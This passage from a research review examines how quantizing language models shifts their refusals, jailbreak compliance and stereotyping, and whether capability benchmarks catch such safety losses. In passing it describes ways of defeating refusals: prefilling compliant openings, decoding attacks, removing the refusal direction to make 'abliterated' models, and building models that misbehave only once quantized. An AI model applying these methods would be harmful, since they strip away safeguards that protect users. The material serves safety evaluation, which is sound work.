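| AWQ | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |

The effect of compression on the GPTQ and AWQ builds depended on the test language, with a slight improvement in English and a loss of 5.6 to 7.0 points in Korean. Each build has the same weights in every language, so neither size nor compression method can explain the difference. Weak safety training in Korean might explain it, but the original model was almost as weak in Arabic, where the builds lost less than 1.5 points. The English results also depended on the questions, with attack success for the two builds rising by 2.6 to 2.9 points on one set of harmful questions and falling by 0.7 on another.

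The choice of judge can also change the size of the measured loss. In some of Kadadekar's builds, the loss was roughly half as large with a model judge as with the keyword rule. A model judge can also understate the loss. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and had Qwen2.5-3B continue, 4-bit rounding raised harmful replies by 6.2 points according to a model judge. Kaya's own labels gave an increase of 19.4 points, with a wide interval of 6.0 to 33.4. An ensemble of judges would not necessarily fix this if they all overlook replies that only begin to comply.

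The remaining possible explanation is the particular build. Kaya made AWQ and default round-to-nearest builds of Llama-3.2-3B with the same number of bits per weight. The default build complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original model, but the AWQ build did not reproduce this change. Q4_K_M builds made with llama.cpp didn't change the behaviour of either model in which Kaya had found a shift. One of the GPTQ builds failed, with a likelihood loss of 9.3 nats per token, compared with 0.04 for the GPTQ build of the other model.

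Calibration text, which is used to guide quantization, is one reason two builds with the same label may behave differently. *Q-resafe* (2025) warns that it can introduce safety risks of its own. Calibration text cannot be the only reason, since Kaya's default builds used none and two of them still changed.

Differences between builds would explain the conflicting AWQ results better than model size, safety training or compression method does, and would also explain the wide spread in Kharinaev and colleagues' results. This explanation is unproven, because no one has run Kadadekar's AWQ files and Prasad and Pal's on the same prompts, in the same software and with the same judges. Kadadekar also ran the original models and the AWQ builds in different software, which could account for much of the gap.

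### Most builds are safe, but which ones?

If Prasad and Pal's models are typical, perhaps one build in nine has a clear safety failure. This base rate is the risk a developer takes in approving a build about which nothing else is known. The proxy rule rests on the further claim that the capability score separates the failing builds from the others.

Let $F$ mean that a build has lost safety and $K$ that it has kept its capability score. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an approved build is a failure is

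$$P(F \mid K) = \frac{P(K \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(K \mid F)\,P(F) + P(K \mid \text{not } F)\,\bigl(1-P(F)\bigr)}.$$

If failing builds keep their scores as often as safe ones do, then $P(K \mid F) = P(K \mid \text{not } F)$, and the formula reduces to $P(F)$. The benchmark has added nothing. Take 900 builds, of which 100 have lost safety, and suppose 95% of the safe ones keep their capability scores:

| Capability score | Failing builds approved | Safe builds approved | Failures among approved builds |
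|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrelated to safety | 95 of 100 | 760 of 800 | 11.1% |
| Detects nine failures in ten | 10 of 100 | 760 of 800 | 1.3% |

Most approved builds are safe in both rows, but the capability score contributes to this only in the lower row. If an 11% risk were acceptable, a developer could skip the benchmark and approve every build.

To support using capability benchmarks as a proxy for safety, a study would have to measure both capability and safety in the same compressed models and include enough safety failures to show whether capability scores detect them. The studies in which safety survives compression only partly meet these requirements.

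Kharinaev and colleagues measured accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents. For Mistral-7B, accuracy would have been a useful guide to safety. The 4-bit QUIK build did worst on the multiple-choice safety test, and its accuracy fell from 71.8% to 51.9%, while AWQ, the safest 4-bit method, kept 70.8%. Accuracy would have been misleading for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the three 4-bit builds, AWQ kept the most accuracy (67.2%, compared with the original's 68.4%) but was the one with a clear loss of safety, while QUIK was the safest and kept the least accuracy (65.5%). A developer who allowed a loss of two points would have approved the AWQ build and rejected the QUIK one.

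Agnihotri and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B show how much depends on the choice of capability test. These are changes from the original in percentage points:

| Build | MMLU accuracy | Instructions followed | Harmful requests fulfilled | Deceptive requests fulfilled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| INT8 | +0.3 | −3.0 | −1.3 | +4.3 |
| AWQ | −1.2 | −5.7 | −3.7 | +2.7 |
| INT4 | −4.4 | −1.0 | +4.3 | +11.0 |

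The INT4 build lost the most accuracy on MMLU and became the most deceptive, so MMLU identifies the right build. The instruction-following test instead identifies the AWQ build, which fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original. With 300 prompts per safety test, only the 11-point rise in deception is clearly larger than chance, so the table contains only one clear safety failure for a benchmark to detect.

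The smaller Qwen3-1.7B contains a more obvious one. All figures are percentages:

| Measure | Original | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 45.9 | 46.8 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| BBQ, multiple choice | 50.4 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 47.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, written answers | 42.6 | 39.9 | 38.8 | 23.2 |
| HumanEval, programming | 41.5 | 40.9 | 38.4 | 9.2 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 56.7 | 59.8 | 60.2 | 77.6 |
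| Repetitive replies to harmful requests | 3.1 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 42.0 |

The INT4 build would have ranked first on TruthfulQA, but any developer who ran the programming test would have discarded it. The rise in fulfilled requests may also be partly a labelling error. Since 77.6% of replies counted as fulfilling the request and 42.0% as repetitive, at least 19.6% counted as both. Some of those replies were probably broken text that the judge mislabelled as compliance.

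The proxy rule works best in cases like this, where the compressed model is so badly damaged that a capability test can detect the damage. The damage probably also limits the harm the model can do. The rule is less reliable for compressed models that still work well.

Kaya measured capability as the loss in likelihood on the original's own replies to harmless prompts. For the 4-bit builds of Qwen2.5-3B, the losses compare as follows with the change in harmful replies when the researcher supplied a compliant opening:

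| Build | Bits per weight | Likelihood loss, nats per token | Change in harmful replies, points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Groups of 32 weights | 5.00 | 0.108 | +4.1 |
| Mixed 4-bit and 6-bit | 4.77 | 0.114 | +8.0 |
| Groups of 64 weights | 4.50 | 0.144 | +6.2 |
| MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format | 4.25 | 0.265 | −0.7 |

The build with by far the largest loss of likelihood was the only one whose safety did not get worse. A developer who ranked the four builds by likelihood and discarded the lowest would have discarded the safest. The forced opening makes this a test of how easily someone can bypass the model's refusals, so the figures don't apply to ordinary conversations. But they compare several builds of one model on the same prompts, as a test of the rule should.

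A capability score would be most useful for SmolLM3-3B, the clear exception in the most favourable study. Prasad and Pal's main findings cover attack success and the stability of decisions, and include no capability score for the 4-bit build. If the build's benchmark accuracy dropped sharply, a developer using the proxy rule would have caught the only clear failure among the nine models. If accuracy held, SmolLM3 is a hidden failure, and the developer would have released a build with nearly twice the original's attack success. Prasad and Pal do identify a warning sign, the original's weak resistance to attacks, but it came from a safety test.

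## Why refusal can change when capability does not

Rounding changes almost every weight in a model, yet in some builds it changes refusals without changing capability scores. One possible reason is that refusal is fragile, so any disturbance of that size would weaken it. Another is that the outcome depends on exactly which weights are rounded up and which are rounded down. Kaya tried to separate these explanations by disturbing Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in other patterns. Kaya fixed the main tests and decision rules before collecting the relevant data, but stored the plan in a private code repository rather than a public registry.

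### The size of the error or its pattern

Kaya found that two models shifted in opposite directions. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than the original, and its refusal rate on harmless requests in the same style was 5.7 percentage points higher. The 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B was more likely than the original to continue a harmful reply already begun for it. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift.

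For every matrix of weights $W$, let $E$ be the rounding error, meaning the rounded weights minus the original ones. Kaya made altered copies of the form $W + aE$. With $a = 1$ the copy has the same weights as the 4-bit build. With $a = -1$ it is a mirror image, in which each weight has moved equally far the other way. Other copies have half or twice the error, or the same errors shuffled among the weights of a group. For the five weights rounded earlier with a step of 0.10, the copies would look like this:

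| Original | Rounded | Mirror | Half | Double | One shuffle |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.84 |
| 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.085 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.305 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The mirrored and shuffled copies are exactly as far from the original as the rounded copy is. Kaya also made copies with Gaussian noise, scaled so that each matrix row moved as far as it did under rounding. All these copies stay at 16 bits because most of their values do not fit a 4-bit format.

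Kaya tested each model in the setting where its 4-bit build had shifted. The copies of Qwen2.5-3B received 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already written. The copies of Llama-3.2-3B received 400 jailbreak prompts and opened their own replies. These are the changes from the original in the share of harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points, by the model judge's labels:

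| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error added to 16-bit weights | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of three shuffled and three Gaussian copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

On average, refusal hardly changed in the shuffled and Gaussian copies. If any disturbance weakened refusal, it would have shifted in the same direction as in the 4-bit build. Reversing the rounding error reversed the sign of both shifts, although neither reversed result is significant by itself. A larger error produced a larger shift. Kaya concludes that the direction of each shift depends on the specific rounding error.

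However, some of the random copies also shifted a lot. Two shuffled copies of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreaks 6.0 and 7.3 points less often, and one Gaussian copy complied 6.5 points more often. The three shuffled copies averaged a change of −4.8 points, almost half the real shift. Kaya's confidence intervals account for variation among prompts but not among random errors, and Kaya ran the full set of controls only for the two models that had shown a shift. Four-bit rounding may therefore act much like another random error, and these two builds may have shifted a lot by chance. Whether or not they did, a developer cannot predict from the number of bits whether refusals will rise or fall.

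At 8 bits, no build had a significant shift after correction for multiple tests. With the opening supplied, however, only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit replies matched the original's token for token, and the judge's label changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts. The changes mostly cancelled out, leaving net shifts of +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points in the three models. At 4 bits, the label changed on 8.0% to 18.5% of prompts.

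### Why likelihood misses a small error

The copy of Llama-3.2-3B with half the 4-bit build's rounding error lost 0.005 nats per token on harmless replies, about an eighth of the 4-bit build's loss of 0.038. Kaya considers this loss too small for a perplexity check to detect. Yet the copy's compliance with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 points, more than half of the 4-bit build's drop.

A standard approximation helps to explain why. When the error is small, scaling it by $a$ changes the model's predictions and its refusal rate $R$ roughly as follows:

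$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,a^2\,E^\top F E, \qquad \Delta R \approx a\,(g \cdot E).$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its weights, and $g$ is the gradient of the refusal rate. The left-hand formula has no term proportional to $a$ because a model predicts its own text as well as possible. Its loss is therefore at a minimum, and a small change to the weights in any direction raises it very little. The refusal rate is usually at neither a minimum nor a maximum, so it changes in proportion to the error. Halving the error halves the change in refusals but cuts the divergence to a quarter, which is also why Pinsker's inequality contains a square root.

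Kaya's measurements roughly fit this pattern. Likelihood in Llama-3.2-3B fell under both the real error (by 0.038 nats) and its mirror image (by 0.061 nats), while compliance moved in opposite directions under the two. Halving the error reduced the likelihood loss to 23% of its original size in Qwen2.5-3B and to 13% in Llama-3.2-3B. The fit is loose partly because Kaya scored replies made of the most probable tokens, while the approximation assumes randomly sampled tokens.

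This argument concerns likelihood, but developers more often look at benchmark accuracy. Kaya ran no task benchmarks, which might have revealed a change that did not show up in likelihood. The experiments cover only three small models from two developers, with one reply per prompt. Kaya was the only human annotator and labelled only the replies with a supplied opening. The jailbreak results depend on two model judges. The 10.3-point drop in Llama-3.2-3B is based on the main judge, itself a 4-bit model. The drop was 7.2 points when Llama Guard 3 was the judge.

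### Refusals settled in the first few tokens

Several researchers have looked for the part of the model that rounding disturbs, and one explanation involves how safety training works. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025) found that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. The model usually continues as it began, refusing after "I can't" and helping after "Sure". A small disturbance to those first tokens could therefore change the rest of the reply.

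Kaya's results with different numbers of supplied tokens show how much the opening matters. The figures are the percentages of 562 harmful requests that led to a harmful reply, first for the original and then for the 4-bit build:

| Compliant tokens supplied | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.6 → 4.3 | 6.4 → 4.4 |
| 2 | 10.9 → 17.6 | 29.0 → 29.4 |
| 8 | 18.0 → 24.2 | 30.6 → 30.6 |

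In the original Llama-3.2-3B, two tokens raised harmful replies from 6.4% to 29.0%, and six more added almost nothing. Kaya then reran the 400 jailbreak prompts with every reply beginning "Sure, here is". The 10-point difference between the original model and its 4-bit build shrank to 1.3 points, with an interval that included zero. For this model, rounding seems to have changed little besides how replies begin.

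The account fits Qwen2.5-3B less well. Its 4-bit build was still more compliant after eight supplied tokens, so rounding must also have affected choices later in the reply. More generally, depending on a few tokens can't be enough to make a behaviour fragile, because a multiple-choice answer can depend on a single token and accuracy on such questions usually survives 4-bit rounding. The model must also be less certain about the tokens that decide the behaviour.

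Across his 45 compressed builds, Kadadekar found that those that lost more refusals tended to open their refusals in more varied ways (a correlation of 0.78 in magnitude) and to write longer refusals (0.66). Part of this link comes from the measurement itself, because his keyword rule misses refusals phrased in unusual words. He also measured first-token entropy, or how widely the model spreads its probability over possible first tokens, but the change in entropy did not distinguish the hidden failures from other builds.

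### The refusal direction and safety neurons

A model's activations at a given layer form a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) traced refusal to one direction in that space, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Removing the component along this direction from a model's activations largely stops the model from refusing, which is how people make "abliterated" models.

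This direction survives rounding, so the loss of refusals needs another explanation. Kaya cites Chhabra and Khalili (2025), who compared the direction before and after 8-bit and AWQ quantization and found a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means that two directions are identical. Kadadekar measured more than 0.97, an angle of less than about 14 degrees, in all his AWQ and GPTQ builds, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

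A model's position along a direction can change even when the direction does not. Kaya measured this position just before each reply, using the original model's direction. In Qwen2.5-3B, the 4-bit error lowered it by 0.80, and the mirror image of that error raised it by 0.13. Half the error lowered it by 0.36, and twice the error lowered it by 2.16. In Llama-3.2-3B, whose 4-bit build refused more, the error raised the position by 0.13 and its mirror image lowered it by the same amount. So far, these results are what we would expect if position along the direction controlled refusal.

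Position along the refusal direction also fell in some copies that did not become more compliant. It moved by −0.66 in one Gaussian copy of Qwen2.5-3B and by −0.61 in the MXFP4 build. It also fell in the copy of Llama-3.2-3B with twice the error, which refused the most of all. Across all the copies, the rank correlation between position and compliance was −0.44 in Qwen2.5-3B (not significant) and −0.54 in Llama-3.2-3B (barely significant). The refusal direction therefore plausibly describes what some rounding errors disturb, but a developer could not use it to identify the builds that fail.

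Kadadekar also looked at individual neurons. In each layer he examined, he labeled as safety-associated the 5% whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. In the AWQ and GPTQ builds, these neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others ($p < 5 \times 10^{-7}$), which suggests that ordinary quantization does more damage to the neurons involved in refusal.

But the ratio was about the same in builds that failed and builds that did not ($p = 0.979$), so it cannot explain why one build keeps its refusals and another loses them. He also made no comparison with neurons chosen for some other contrast, such as mathematics against prose, and neurons that respond strongly to any particular topic may take more error than average. The sample was only 11 compressed builds and six originals, so these probes could have missed a moderate effect.

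### Narrow margins

Dutta and colleagues found that most correct answers on knowledge tests stay the same after rounding because they have wide margins over the next-best option. Refusals could change more easily if their margins are narrower.

Let $m$ be the score for refusing minus the score for complying, so that the model refuses when $m$ is positive. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026), on AI agents, treats rounding as random noise $\eta$ with an average near zero:

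$$m' = m + \eta.$$

If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, a decision with margin $m$ changes with probability $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose $\sigma$ is 1, the margin on a typical algebra answer is 3, and the margin on a typical refusal is 0.5. The same noise then changes about 0.13% of the algebra answers and 31% of the refusals.

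The agents made similar errors before and after quantization. The two patterns of wrong tool choices had a correlation of 0.97, and only 0.18% of the failures were novel. A Gemma 4 model that sometimes invented plausible-sounding tools did so more often after quantization. One interpretation is that quantization amplifies tendencies the original model already has.

Pure noise changes borderline decisions in both directions, so it lowers the refusal rate only if most borderline prompts are ones the original refused. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, proposed a rule with a systematic part. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), their rule predicted how often decisions flipped in 16 language models:

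$$m' \approx c\,m + b,$$

with $c$ usually below 1. Shrinking a margin never changes its sign, so only the offset $b$, together with any noise around the line, can turn a refusal into compliance. Take $c = 0.9$ and $b = -0.5$. A refusal with a margin of 0.5 ends at −0.05 and becomes compliance, while a refusal with a margin of 4 ends at 3.1 and survives. With $b = +0.5$, some borderline compliance would become refusal instead. An offset that differs from build to build would produce the opposite shifts that Kaya found, and it would leave a capability test alone if most answers on that test have wide margins.

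*Sirius-Tiamat* applied the rule to a small classification model. Rounding shifted the margins down by 0.43 at 4 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits, with growing noise. It hardly scaled them, since $c$ stayed close to 1 down to 4 bits and was 0.95 at 3 bits. Flips occurred mainly at narrow margins. The margin was below 1 for 4% of decisions on prompts like those the model was built for, compared with 59% on public test sets, which explains much of why the same rounding flipped more decisions on the public sets. Margins could differ in the same way between harmless benchmark questions and harmful requests.

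Accuracy can stay level while margins narrow. *HiFA4* (2026) tests a 4-bit format for part of a model's calculations. It compares margins on TruthfulQA and on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, using only questions that every version of the model answered correctly. Direct rounding still narrowed the margins, so those answers became easier to overturn.

There is less evidence about refusals themselves. Kaya describes work by Razan and Shivam (2026), who compared the errors from real 4-bit rounding with random noise and looked at the margin on the first token. The refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the original model, as this account predicts. Real rounding broke more refusals than the noise model predicted, so noise does not fully explain the change.

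Unlike the refusal direction, the margin account predicts which prompts will flip. It could also explain why the model in Kadadekar's results that refused over nine in ten harmful prompts lost the most refusals, since a model can have a high refusal rate even if its margins are narrow on nearly every prompt. But Kadadekar did not measure those margins. His closest measurements, of changes in the models' confidence, did not separate the failing builds from the rest.

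### Calibration text and further training

GPTQ measures error only on the layer inputs produced by its sample of calibration text. If one input to a layer is active mainly on harmful requests and the sample contains none, errors in the weights applied to that input add almost nothing to the total error that GPTQ minimises. GPTQ could therefore weaken refusals while preserving performance on ordinary text.

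*Q-resafe* reports the most dramatic results on this subject, though most of them concern training. Its team quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct with the help of three small datasets. One held ten ordinary conversations. Another held ten instructions that contained nothing toxic, paired with replies meant to make the model compliant. The last held ten harmful requests with harmful replies. The table gives the attack success rates of the 4-bit builds on AdvBench, in percent, with the three datasets in that order:

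| Method | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Gemma-7B-Instruct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original, without quantization | 0.3 | 9.2 |
| AQLM | 18.5 / 75.5 / 77.4 | 25.3 / 69.9 / 55.4 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 / 82.9 / 71.2 | 20.7 / 68.4 / 52.9 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 / 83.4 / 85.3 | 39.4 / 68.6 / 61.3 |

LLM-QAT trains all the weights with rounding in place, and QLoRA trains a small set of additional weights on top of a 4-bit model. The AQLM builds were also fine-tuned. All three methods therefore trained the model on the examples, and even light fine-tuning can weaken a full-precision model's refusals. Without a 16-bit model trained on the same ten examples, nobody can tell how much of the damage came from rounding. The team also took the harmful examples from AdvBench, the collection it then used for testing.

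Chat quality fell much less than safety. The Llama builds scored between 6.40 and 6.71 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.65 for the original. A developer who checked only this score could have approved the LLM-QAT build, which scored slightly above the original but fulfilled 16.9% of harmful requests even when its ten examples were harmless.

The fourth method, AWQ, involves no such training, but its figures need a different comparison. The team tested the AWQ builds under a "decoding attack", which varies how the model samples its replies. The paper compares the resulting 42.4% for Llama's 4-bit build with the original's 0.3% in ordinary use. Under the same attack and sampling setting, the original fulfilled 25.1% of requests, so the increase is about 17 points. For Gemma, the matching figures are 10.4% and 17.9%.

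How ordinary calibration text affects refusal is still an open question. *Q-resafe* varied the data only for methods that also train on it. A direct test would be to make several GPTQ builds of one model from different calibration samples, some containing harmful requests and refusals, and compare how often the builds refuse.

### Training changes smaller than a rounding step

Rounding might also undo safety training directly. Safety training usually comes late and changes each weight only slightly. If the rounding step is 0.10 and training moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44, both values round to 0.40, so the compressed model has the same weight it would have had without the training.

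Rounding enlarges some small changes. If training moved a weight from 0.44 to 0.46, the rounded value changes from 0.40 to 0.50, five times the change that training made. For weights spread evenly between the levels, a change of 0.02 vanishes in 80% of cases and becomes 0.10 in the other 20%, so the average change is still 0.02. If training raised 1,000 such weights by 0.02 each, the total change is 20 before rounding and typically between 19 and 21 afterwards. Rounding therefore does not reliably erase training that moved many weights in the same direction.

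The result is much more haphazard when the changes are tiny compared with the step. If training moved each of those 1,000 weights by a thousandth of a step, only about one would reach a new level.

This effect can be tested on unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget particular information, such as private data, without harming anything else. That aim favours small changes to the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. According to *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), their tests showed that quantization can bring back up to 83% of the information a model was supposed to have forgotten. An ordinary benchmark would not reveal the change, but questions about the forgotten material would.

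If the same thing happened to refusals, quantized models would drift back towards the model as it was before safety training. Some of Wee and colleagues' results fit this. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about unsafe situations, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.3% before instruction and safety training and 62.6% after it. When four advanced methods rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, the trained model's scores fell to between 51.6% and 57.5%. But the quantized models also lost 2.7 to 5.7 points on 11 ordinary tasks, so general damage could account for part of the fall. Kaya's Llama-3.2-3B fits this explanation less well, because it refused more, whereas a model losing its safety training should refuse less.

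### Restoring safety at equal accuracy

Repair methods also provide evidence. If a repair method can change a compressed model's safety without changing its accuracy, accuracy does not determine safety, whatever the mechanism.

Wee and colleagues changed what the quantization procedure tries to preserve. Their objective rewards a build for staying close to the safety-trained model and for staying away from the earlier, pre-trained one:

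$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{trained}}\,\|\,p_{\text{build}}) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{earlier}}\,\|\,p_{\text{build}}).$$

The first term uses the 500 most probable next tokens, and the second uses the 500 on which the two reference models disagree most. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.75. The procedure uses ordinary Wikipedia text and needs no safety examples.

*Q-resafe* describes a way to repair AWQ builds by keeping the most safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounding the rest. The method identifies those weights by how strongly each one affects the model's predictions on a calibration set.

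In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) weakened Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals by fine-tuning it on ordinary instructions mixed with up to 20% harmful examples. They then quantized the model to 8 bits, choosing the scaling and clipping settings to move its activations on harmful prompts away from those on harmless ones.

| Study | Safety without repair → with | Capability without repair → with |
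|---|---|---|
| Wee and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | SafetyBench: 57.5% → 60.1% | 11 tasks: 65.3% → 65.5% |
| *Q-resafe*, Llama-2-7B, AWQ | Attack success: 42.4% → 25.0% | MT-Bench: 6.51 → 6.52 |
| Tan and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Harmful score: 37.3 → 7.6 | MMLU: 47.9% → 47.2% |

Wee and colleagues' gain has the weakest evidence behind it. SafetyBench tests whether a model recognises unsafe situations, which is closer to knowledge than to refusal. Their score also varied by about a point across settings, and the 60.1% comes from the best one. On Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B, their method beat the best competing method on safety by only 0.8 and 0.3 points, and ordinary accuracy fell by 1.1 and 0.6.

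The *Q-resafe* repair brought the attack success rate back to the original model's 25.1% under the same sampling setting. However, keeping some weights at 16 bits also reduces the overall rounding error, which could explain the improvement. Testing whether the choice of weights mattered would require a comparison with a build that protects the same number of weights chosen at random.

The same doubt applies to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, whose main results come from builds that keep 60% of the weights at 16 bits. These builds average about 11 bits per weight, more than a plain 8-bit build needs. The method compares squared gradients to select weights that matter more for safety and fairness than for general text. In Llama-3.1-8B, safe replies to harmful Korean prompts rose from 9.6% in the AWQ build to 66.1% in the protected one,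 while SafetyBench accuracy stayed near 76%. The original model gave only 15.2% safe replies, so the protection must have done more than restore its behavior. The protected build may have become more likely to refuse Korean prompts in general, as Kaya's 4-bit Llama did with anything resembling a jailbreak.

Tan and colleagues give the clearest case of refusal changing while capability barely does. By adjusting only the settings of an 8-bit quantization, they lowered the harmful score by about 30 points and MMLU accuracy by 0.7. The damage they repaired came from fine-tuning, so their result is not evidence that ordinary rounding harms refusals, but it does show how much freedom a quantization procedure has to change a model's behavior. Egashira and colleagues (2024, 2025, cited in Kaya) used the same freedom to construct models that behave well at full precision and misbehave once a user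 quantizes them.

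## How the choice of safety test changes the answer

Safety tests can measure refusal, stereotyping, deception or toxic language. A compressed model can still refuse harmful requests as often as it did before compression but get worse on one of the others. The test format also matters, because a model that picks the unbiased option from a list may still write a stereotype in its own answer.

### Short tests and open-ended answers

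Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, compared the two formats on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, from the 16-bit original down to a build with 1.13 bits per weight. His short tests were plain harmful requests, XSTest's harmless questions, and BBQ items with the key information missing. For the open-ended test he used 320 questions from MBTP, a stereotype benchmark, in eight languages and 13 social categories. One user asks how to respond to a queer partner's "drama", and another asks how strictly to schedule workshops in Lisbon and Havana. A judge model then decided whether each answer endorsed a stereotype. All figures are percentages:

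| Test | 16 bits | 5.24 bits | 2.79 bits | 1.13 bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
| Harmless questions refused (XSTest) | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Ambiguous BBQ items answered correctly | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| MMLU-Redux (a corrected MMLU) | 94.7 | 95.2 | 93.4 | 87.7 |
| GSM8K mathematics | 98.7 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 96.7 |
| Open-ended stereotypes, judge Claude Sonnet 5 | not run | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |
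| Open-ended stereotypes, judge Qwen3-8B | not run | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |

In every build Ferrara tested, Claude labeled about a quarter of the open-ended answers as endorsing a stereotype. Scores on the short safety tests hardly changed, even in the smallest build, which lost 7 points on MMLU-Redux. Judged by refusals alone, that loss of accuracy would be a false alarm about safety.

He calls this difference between the formats the "selective gap" and considers it robust because it appears under every judge. But its size depends heavily on the judge. Qwen3-8B labeled 4.2% of the 5.24-bit build's open-ended answers as endorsing a stereotype, while 3.0% of the build's BBQ answers were wrong, a difference of only 1.2 percentage points.

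The factor of three to 14 in his policy article seems to be the reduction in size rather than an error in the label, since dividing 16 bits by the measured 5.24 and 1.13 bits per weight gives about three and 14. In *QuantiBias*, the labels overstate the compression by 11% to 40%.

### The missing figure for the original

Ferrara did not run the open-ended test on the 16-bit original, so his results can't show how many of the stereotypes came from compression, or whether any did. In his policy article, he writes that whatever changes is "attributable to compression alone", but the test can't measure a change without a result from the original. He does concede in the same article that a rise in bias with compression is the less certain claim.

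The original probably writes stereotypes too. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) found harmful stereotypes in the open-ended writing of every model evaluated, regardless of size or capability. Ferrara's tests of five other model families, most with 7 to 12 billion weights, also support this. In a sample of 60 answers per build, which included 8-bit builds, Claude found stereotypes in 20% to 30% of each family's answers. The 8-bit builds are the closest thing to a baseline because they usually behave much like their originals. By Qwen3-8B's labels, the rate rose between 8 and 2 bits in three families and fell in two, but no change exceeded sampling error.

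For Qwen3.6-27B, the evidence of a rise also depends on the judge. The rate nearly doubled between 5.24 and 1.13 bits by Qwen3-8B's labels, but those labels are unreliable here. In a smaller trial, they were uncorrelated with those of either Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed with each other on 85% of answers. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation with capability doesn't by itself make a safety benchmark good. Labels that are mostly noise would also produce a low correlation.

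By Claude's labels, the rate rose by 2.9 points between 5.24 and 2.79 bits and then stayed level. With 1,920 answers per build, the largest sample in the study, a rough 95% interval for that rise is 0.2 to 5.6 points. The real interval is wider because the answers include several replies to each question. The 1.13-bit build adds little evidence. Ferrara describes it as a separate model with low precision throughout, so it may differ from the others in more than rounding.

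Some individual labels are also doubtful. Ferrara lists 48 questions for which Qwen3-8B labelled every answer from the 5.24-bit build neutral but at least one answer from the 1.13-bit build stereotyped. He lists none that changed in the opposite direction. A separate judge rated the severity of the 48 stereotyped answers from 0 to 4. The average score was 1.83; 33 answers scored at least 2, ten scored 0 and none scored 4. One answer that scored at least 2 was written for a Spanish-speaking user who wanted a paragraph praising the dedication of a team with Bolivian and Ecuadorian members. It praised those colleagues' dedication, creativity and team spirit.

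In other cases the user had asked for the stereotype. One user asked for a joke based on a cliché about Chinese people. The 5.24-bit build refused, but the 1.13-bit build wrote the joke. The refusal test did not detect this lost refusal because the requests in that test are more plainly harmful.

### Stronger evidence from a second benchmark

Ferrara's best evidence of a compression effect comes from CEB, another open-ended bias benchmark, which shares no questions with MBTP. An independent judge labeled 13.5% of continuations as biased at 5.24 bits and 23.0% at 2.79 bits. With about 960 replies per build, the 95% interval for this rise is roughly 6 to 13 points. Qwen3-8B's labels showed a larger rise, from 3.5% to 21.9%.

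Over the same step, MMLU-Redux fell by 1.8 points and GSM8K by 0.6. Ferrara ran CEB only on the compressed builds, so the original's CEB rate is again unknown. If the original is no more biased than the 5.24-bit build, the 2.79-bit build is a hidden failure that refusal tests and BBQ would also have missed.

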